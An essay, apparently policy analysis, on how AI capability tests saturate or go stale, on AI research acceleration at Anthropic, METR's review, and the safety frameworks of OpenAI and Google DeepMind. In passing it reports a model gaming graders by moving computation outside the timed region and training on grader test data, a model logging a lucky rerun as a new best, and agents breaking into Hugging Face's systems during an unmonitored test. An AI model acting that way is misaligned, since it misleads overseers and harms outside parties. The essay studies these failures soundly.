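Models ran out of tasks to solve on Cybench, but several of these research tasks have no maximum score, so they can still show that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. They can no longer support a claim that a model lacks the skills for research, because Mythos Preview falls short of only one reference score, on the compiler task. Anthropic has stopped using the results to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. It has also dropped other tasks, which did have a maximum score, because they no longer separated recent models.

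The kernel task shows that a low score on this suite could rise sharply with a different scaffold. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, just under the 8-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427-fold, well past the 40-hour mark and above Mythos Preview's result with the standard scaffold.

Scores could also be too high. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check the best remaining ones.

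The suite had been becoming less informative for some time. In *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, wunan relayed a complaint that all the AI research tests in an earlier Claude system card were close to saturation and that Anthropic had offered very little other evidence against an imminent acceleration.

### Version 3.0 and the risk reports

Before February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". Anthropic's system cards therefore presented test results as evidence that a model had crossed a threshold ("rule-in") or had not ("rule-out").

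Version 3.0, adopted that month, still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic publishes this assessment in regular risk reports that cover all its models, their capabilities and the protections around them. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis.

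Moving from scores to judgement suits a period when tests become outdated quickly, because one saturated test no longer decides the outcome. It also makes the decision harder to check. A reader can compare a score with a published threshold, but an overall assessment depends on how much weight the company gives each piece of evidence.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests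 of the model.

Much of the other evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among the evidence the February report relied on.

### The judgement on Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer reached this view from conversations with employees and from watching how research was going. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to make the basis for such a judgement clear to outsiders.

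Anthropic tried to explain the basis for its judgement with examples. In one, the model wrote a tutorial on optimising code for an AI chip, and the user found four factual errors, some only after asking for a fact-check. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. A researcher who did this would be hard to trust with a project, but doing it could raise the score on a test that keeps only the best result. Because the examples came from a search of internal complaints, they illustrate the model's weaknesses but don't show how often they occur.

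Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. With the previous model, similar numbers fell after Anthropic talked the question through with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen again, but it did not have those conversations this time. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share of staff who thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer might be as high as 27%.

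Outside testers gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. The result could understate the model's ability, since it had little time to run experiments. But the problem was unusually well defined and easy to check, so the result is a poor guide to how the model would do on most research.

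Anthropic admitted that it had discovered oversights late in the evaluation that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and it was not confident that it had found them all. The card also describes a software fault that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text they can take in at once), even if they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores did not change its earlier decisions.

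### How the trend test works

With the research tasks saturated, Anthropic added a test of how fast its models were improving. The test uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which places about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic keeps only its own models that set a new high when they appeared. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

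Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide partly because so few models follow each breakpoint. In an invented example, the index rises by 1 point a month before the breakpoint. Three later models, released two months apart, then score 150, 153 and 158. The line through them rises by 2 points a month, so the ratio is 2. If the last score should have been 155, the ratio drops to 1.25.

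Saturation makes the test even noisier. Most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they provide little information about how far its capabilities exceed them. A trend built from old tests has some of their problems, even though it does not depend on any single one.

Anthropic calls the method backward-looking because a model's score reflects the work that went into building it. If AI helped build Mythos Preview, that help came from earlier models. Anthropic therefore argued that Mythos Preview could not have caused the bend in the trend. But the method also could not rule out that Mythos Preview would cause acceleration, because any such effect would appear only in its successors' scores.

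Anthropic also uses the trend to rule out acceleration by AI, because if progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it. This is reasonable as a first check, but AI could be making a large contribution that offsets a slowdown from other causes, such as harder remaining research problems. This problem did not arise in April, because the test found an acceleration and Anthropic had to explain it.

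Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

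### From faster researchers to faster progress

Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. The company estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much lower figure. In this model, capabilities grow through better algorithms, at rate a, and through more training compute, at rate c. If algorithmic progress becomes k times as fast and compute growth stays the same, overall progress doubles when

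ka + c = 2(a + c), so k = 2 + c/a.

Cotra puts k at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour, so a k-fold speedup requires labour to become k² times as productive, or 4 to 9 times. Because researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

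By October, Anthropic staff were reporting a 12-fold productivity gain from the best internal model. That is enough to double progress on Cotra's estimate, but far too little on Anthropic's April estimate, which put the required gain at 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the April estimate implies that a 12-fold gain makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The same survey result can therefore put the company on either side of the threshold, depending on how productivity is assumed to affect progress.

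The survey result is weak evidence because it came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR's earlier research found that people have trouble estimating such gains accurately. Measures of output avoid this problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code does not necessarily produce a better model.

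### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access to internal data so the team could assess the acceleration, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. It studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

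METR's access was limited. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR judged the company's records and did not run its own tests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimates behind this judgement vary considerably:

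| METR's analysis of benchmark scores | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about benchmark difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 1.4 figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

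*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. The newer, unreleased internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. METR dated each of them by the day it became available to most employees, so they could be placed on the same timeline as public releases.

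METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had removed the day or two of work each used to need. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus either.

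Summaries can easily leave out these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) does mention the restriction, and cautions that the result may not carry over to more complex work.

### How the August report described the acceleration

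In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

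METR's criticism is sound. The uncertainty was too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording suggested a safe margin that the evidence did not show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

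### A threshold met on expected progress

The policy's wording had also changed by this time. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is plausibly the cause. Including expected progress makes the test less backward-looking, because the company no longer has to wait for the next generation of models to see what the current one contributed.

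In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), the company also said its current models had not crossed it. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

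On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

This is consistent with the July wording, but neither it nor the public numbers settle whether Cotra was right about the models Anthropic already had. METR's best guess was that the pace had doubled, but if AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR's baseline also included a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. However, the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's redacted evidence may be stronger than what it could publish.

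Acting on a forecast helps safety because protections take time to build. But it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to test, because repeating an old evaluation cannot confirm or refute a forecast about models that do not yet exist.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Judgement allowed Anthropic and METR to use evidence that no fixed test contains. They could ask who had made an advance, check whether an impressive claim held up, and look at models the public had never seen. By April, the old research tasks could no longer rule anything out. Returning to a fixed score would make the decision easier to check but less informative.

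METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration and its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already explained that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer was to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged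 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The concern about other developers has some force as a safety argument. If the danger is that AI research goes too fast, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which of the hidden details would help a competitor.

In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies need detailed public evidence to learn from each other's safety practices, because sharing it privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed than company staff do, need it to help set standards. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careful investigation and a superficial one look the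 same, and a company could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

That last objection applies even if METR's work was excellent. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so another competent team might reach a different answer. Access did help with the February survey, where METR found the miscounted reply only because it could compare the report with the underlying answers.

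Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible because evaluators have to protect trade secrets and have limited time. There are partial remedies. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator examine the same records without seeing METR's conclusions. Agreement between the two would show that the verdict did not depend on one team's reading, although both would still rely on records Anthropic supplied.

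## Safety thresholds in company policies and law

Anthropic's policy relies on an overall judgement, so one outdated test no longer settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Other developers have similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers are now also subject to legal rules under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act). They can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

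Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's policy sets an expiry date for test results. Both call for strong elicitation whenever the company tests a model. But the triggers for a new test are mostly changes the company makes to the model or its release, and a test can become outdated without any such change.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI defines both thresholds by what a model could do in the world. For example, a model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available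 in 2021 did.

OpenAI aims to measure everything that the attackers it has in mind could get a model to do. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If it plans to release the weights, it should also train the model further, as an attacker could.

A fixed scaffold from two years ago would not meet this standard. But the standard applies only when OpenAI runs a test, and the framework covers a "new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a threshold without suitable safeguards in place. OpenAI's examples are:

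- a new frontier model;
- a much more capable agent;
- a major change in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights;
- a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

Everything on this list is something OpenAI does. The list does not include the passage of time or a better scaffold published by someone else. For those cases, OpenAI promises to follow advances in elicitation and to "reassess our evaluations as needed".

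An outdated low score can also affect later models. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below High, it ordinarily takes no extra measures for fine-tuned, compressed or distilled versions of that model unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. If the original test missed part of the model's capability, the error carries over to those versions.

OpenAI has a way to check whether its automated tests are valid. It chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are test scores that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, can then check the automated results. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides whether a deep dive is needed. It is supposed to consider how sound the tests are, but if the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, it may conclude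 that the model is below High without ordering a deep dive. A test that has become too weak also produces low scores, so the group may not order a deep dive when one is most needed.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without further protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also introduces lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

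Google's elicitation standard covers more future development than OpenAI's. Google's testers try to use suitable scaffolds, computing budgets and other aids so that they can assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Read literally, this includes tools that nobody has built yet, but Google does not explain how testers should estimate how much capability those tools will add.

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It assesses a later version again if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, Google looks at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run short versions of its dangerous capability tests. This screening compares versions of a model,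 so it would not catch a new scaffold that makes an unchanged version more dangerous. Google says it may test more often if fast progress is reducing its safety buffer, but it does not commit to a schedule.

The first version of the framework, from 2024, was more specific. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. This schedule called for tests even when nobody suspected a problem. But it depended on changes to the model, so a better scaffold for a finished model would not have prompted a new test.

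For automated AI research, Google also looks at how much models are speeding up its own work, because it does not expect anyone else to work much harder than it does on using models for this purpose. For misuse, by contrast, it accepts that its tests need to be conservative, because attackers may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous capabilities than its testers do. A model reaches the first of Google's two research thresholds if it "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. Evidence from real work does not saturate the way a set of tasks does, but it arrives only after the acceleration has begun, which is also a drawback of Anthropic's trend test.

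### The EU Code and SB 53 in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, both as its published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. The document uses OpenAI's own risk tiers.

For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training, riskier integration into its products, and serious incidents. A scaffold built by someone else could also meet this condition, though OpenAI does not list it as an example.

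OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can decide against an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. If "capabilities" means something fixed in the weights, the first exception always applies to a released model. But the word could also mean what people can get out of the model, which a new scaffold can change. This reading fits better with the rest of OpenAI's document, which is concerned with capabilities that emerge in real use and misuse.

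OpenAI reviews its framework as a whole at least once a year for both sets of rules, but it describes no separate schedule for retesting individual models under SB 53. It counts its model reports as the transparency reports that California requires.

The legal framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the Preparedness Framework. Yet the legal framework's upper tiers for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A score that is good evidence against the larger harm may be weaker evidence against the smaller one, so reusing the same tests needs its own justification.

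| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's framework | OpenAI's framework for the EU Code and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must testers draw out? | All that the expected attackers could, using the best available scaffolds | What likely future systems built on the model could do | No separate standard, but "state-of-the-art" tests |
| Does a new frontier model need testing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
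| Does the passage of time trigger a retest? | No | No, but a yearly review of the framework | No, but a six-monthly decision on reports and a yearly review of the framework |
| Does a new outside scaffold trigger one? | Only "as needed" | Not named | Not named, but could undermine the basis for accepting the risk |
| Does an incident trigger one? | Not named | Can lead to an updated risk assessment | A serious incident can lead to a new assessment and report |
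| Must the company show that a test is valid? | Expert checks if the internal group asks for them | No separate requirement | Other evidence, such as red teaming, helps validate results |
| Who checks? | Internal group, company leaders and a board committee | Internal governance bodies | Internal group and two company boards |

### A lower bound on a model that is already public

OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. The rule appears in both of its frameworks.

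A low score alone therefore cannot show that a model is below a threshold. The developer also needs a reason to think that better elicitation would not raise the score to that threshold. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but gives no number or method for doing so.

Under the rule, a released model can also cross a threshold with no change to its weights if somebody outside the company builds a better scaffold, as in the hypothetical hacking test where the score rose from 30% to 62%. Under OpenAI's wording, this is not a new deployment, so whether anyone retests the model depends on the promise to follow new techniques.

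A developer cannot add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded, so when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, it has to allow for every later improvement in elicitation, not just those expected before the next test.

OpenAI's rule covers only weak elicitation. Contamination can raise a score above the model's real capability, so developers need a separate check for it.

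### How quickly a safety margin runs out

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between the best score it has measured and the threshold. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" in its legal framework. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels so that a model does not reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Neither framework says how large its margins are.

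Suppose the safety threshold on a hacking test is 60%, and a developer's best setup gets 50% out of a model. The developer releases the model with a margin of 10 points and plans a retest in six months. Outside programmers then improve their scaffolds and prompts, which adds 3 points a month to the score they can reach. That uses up the margin in about three months and ten days. By the retest, the model scores 68% and has been above the threshold for more than two and a half months.

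At that rate, the developer would need a margin of 18 points to last six months. It would need more if its safeguards take time to prepare. If g is the monthly gain, R the number of months between tests, and L the number of months needed to put safeguards in place, the margin m has to satisfy

m ≥ g(R + L).

With a gain of 3 points a month, six months between tests and two months to prepare safeguards, the margin m has to be at least 24 points. If the developer keeps its 10-point margin, it has to retest about every 40 days.

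The calculation assumes that the gains are steady, that the developer can predict them, and that the first test drew out as much capability as the best attackers could at the time. If attackers could already get the model to score 54% in January, the real margin was 6 points and lasted two months. Random error in the score can shorten that time further. The calculation also assumes that a percentage point means about the same throughout the range, which isn't true near a test's ceiling.

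Gains from elicitation often come in jumps, because one new scaffold can make many tasks solvable at once. The retest gives the same result in each of these cases, even though the model spends very different lengths of time above the threshold:

| How the 18 points arrive | Score at the six-month retest | Time above the threshold before the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points every month | 68% | 2.7 months |
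| One jump after one month | 68% | 5 months |
| One jump after five months | 68% | 1 month |

More frequent tests help less if gains come in jumps. Suppose jumps of 12 points arrive at random, once every four months on average. The average gain is still 3 points a month, but a single jump uses up the whole margin. The chance of at least one jump is 22% in the first month and 78% within six months. Monthly tests would limit how long the problem goes unnoticed, but they could not reliably prevent it. Requiring a test whenever a much better scaffold appears would work better in this case than testing on a fixed schedule.

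Real jumps have been larger than 12 points, as with GPT-4 and the CodeR scaffold on SWE-bench Lite. That comparison started from weak elicitation, so a developer that already uses the best available scaffold should expect smaller gains, though it can't know in advance how much smaller.

A developer can avoid estimating the margin by treating a model as having crossed the threshold once the developer can no longer rule this out. OpenAI says it has done this for some models without direct evidence that they had crossed, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. This protects against outdated tests, because a test that no longer measures the capability doesn't count in favour of release. However, a shortage of good tests can then lead to restrictions on a harmless model.

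### Internal judges and limited outside checks

In both companies, mostly insiders decide whether a test still works. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. Its legal framework likewise says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

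Google involves outside experts "as needed". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the new lower thresholds but criticises this arrangement. Google does not specify when it will consult outsiders, what information they will receive, or who inside the company can block a release. An outsider who thinks one of Google's tests is outdated therefore has no defined way to make the company run a better one.

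Governments may also hear about a problem only after the company has found it. Google aims to share information with the authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. If an outdated test places the model below that level, Google has no reason under this rule to tell them. In August 2026, OpenAI told the US administration that it planned to delay a model called Astra, but a White House official described this as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

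Some tests are hard to run without a government. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it has no High or Critical threshold for nuclear risks. Classified tests could use information that companies do not have, and their questions would be less likely to leak into training data. But independent researchers could not examine the questions, so they would have to take the government's word that the test was not outdated.

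### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests, the company said it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities and would slow the model's development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains how the company reached a firmer conclusion.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that was only about four months old. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. Astra took control of the software much more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

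Even a clean score of 100% on ExploitBench would not have shown that Astra was at the Critical level. The benchmark gives models known flaws, whereas one of the two ways to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI therefore also had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This result is much closer to the definition, though inferring "many" systems from two still takes some judgement.

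OpenAI could replace a test that was no longer useful within weeks because its threshold was not tied to a score. But its response shows how much freedom a company has once it decides that a model may have crossed the threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and was writing new safeguards at the time, but someone reading the framework more strictly could have expected a complete stop.

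OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that a revision was still to come. Two weeks later, the company judged Astra by the existing definition.

A separate incident had added to the pressure for a revision. During a run of ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Companies also use their view of a model's capability to decide how closely to guard it during testing, so an underestimate can cause harm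 before release.

### Fixed scores or real-world capabilities

People who want stricter rules often favour thresholds with fixed tests and numbers. A regulator can enforce a rule such as "no release above 50% on this test without these safeguards", and a company can't easily reinterpret it after seeing an inconvenient result. Definitions in words are easier to change or reinterpret. Anthropic, for example, reworded its CB-2 weapons threshold within months. Google's new biology threshold differs from its critical one mainly in covering "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and the GovAI commentary criticises the framework for not explaining the difference in practice.

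A company can also change numerical thresholds if it controls them. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, Google may raise the threshold if it judges the model to be far from the critical level. Raising it makes sense if the alert was set too low, but this also lets the company explain away a warning. Supporters of fixed numbers would answer that an outside body should approve any such change.

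The case for basing thresholds on real-world capabilities is that a fixed test stops measuring the capability the rule is meant to cover. If a 2024 law had named Cybench, its threshold would no longer distinguish between the leading models. Fixing the scaffold is worse, because it could keep a dangerous model below the limit indefinitely. Saturation and contamination tend to put too many models above a fixed limit, which leads to unnecessary precautions. Weak elicitation is more dangerous because it leaves too many models below the limit.

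The best defense of fixed numbers is that a rule can specify the tasks and the score limit but leave the elicitation method open. The developer would have to show that no one can score 50% or more with any available scaffold or budget. This removes much of the risk from an outdated scaffold and still gives regulators a number to check. It does not help if the tasks no longer resemble the threat, or if a model can fail them and still be dangerous in another way.

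METR has drafted a sample policy that gives fixed scores a more limited role. A developer regularly checks that its models score below conservative limits on simple benchmarks, and any model that exceeds them becomes subject to fuller safety measures. METR admits that such benchmarks are only approximate proxies for dangerous capabilities. Under this policy, a false alarm leads to extra work and closer scrutiny, but not necessarily to a ban. A dangerous model could still score below the limits, so they have to be low enough to allow for the higher scores that better elicitation could produce.

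Training compute is another fixed number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood or severity of harm. Legal compute thresholds help determine which models OpenAI's legal framework covers. Compute is much easier to measure than hacking skill, and measuring it involves no test questions that could leak. But a better scaffold does not change a model's training compute, so compute can be used to decide which models need examination, but not to tell whether a released model has become more dangerous.

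Critics charge that companies will interpret capability thresholds to suit themselves. Supporters can respond by calling for a required safety case, a structured argument that sets out the evidence and assumptions behind a claim that the risk is acceptable. Outsiders can then challenge a particular assumption, such as the claim that no better scaffold exists. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and is still working on a framework for them.

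Google already requires a safety case, but only for a model that has reached a critical level. If Google's tests place a model below all the thresholds, the model counts as acceptable without one. An outdated test is most harmful in this second group, where a low score may be the main reason for releasing the model. OpenAI's legal framework comes closer to what is needed, because the company undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A developer could list a much better scaffold or a much larger token budget among those conditions and commit to a new test when one of them occurs.

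A high score on a fixed test can therefore oblige a company to investigate the model further, even if the test is old. A low score should count in favour of release only if the company can show that the test would still detect the capability.

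## Methods for checking that an old test still works

Revalidation means checking again, after something has changed, that a score still supports the conclusion drawn from it. Evaluators have to check the argument that leads from the score to the decision, not just repeat the test, because a weak scaffold, a leaked answer or a faulty task affects the repeat in the same way.

### Four steps, starting with the claim

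Evaluators first write down the claim that the score supports. They then list the assumptions behind it, note which may no longer hold, and run the check that takes the least work and could show that the claim is wrong.

The claim has to name the attacker, the methods and the date, for example "In January 2026, no criminal group using published scaffolds could get this model to solve half of these hacking tasks." Evaluators should settle the wording before they see new results, or they may be tempted to narrow the claim until it fits them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such preregistration as best practice. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, representing government bodies in nine countries and the EU. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistration.

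Most claims of this kind depend on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What could undermine it | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the old and new versions are comparable | New tasks or software | Bridging study | Flaws that both versions share |
| Evaluators got as much out of the model as attackers could | A better scaffold, cheaper tokens | New elicitation | Methods nobody has tried |
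| Success shows skill, and failure shows a lack of it | Leaked answers, broken tasks, refusals | Reading transcripts | Causes that leave no trace in the record |
| The tasks resemble the real threat | New defences or ways of attacking | Evidence from field use or expert work | Rare events and untested targets |

Going through such a list needs no new test runs. Uuk and colleagues had three of their authors independently rate each study of loss of control against fixed questions about its validity, then settled disagreements by majority vote. A company could review its own tests this way. The ratings still depend on judgement. The verdict on one property, situational awareness, was "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

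A check can be much smaller than a full retest. Suppose a model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, the claim is that attackers using it would solve less than 50%, and somebody publishes a better scaffold. The scaffold would overturn the claim only if it let the model solve at least 20 more tasks. Evaluators can test the scaffold on 20 tasks chosen at random from the 70 that the model failed.

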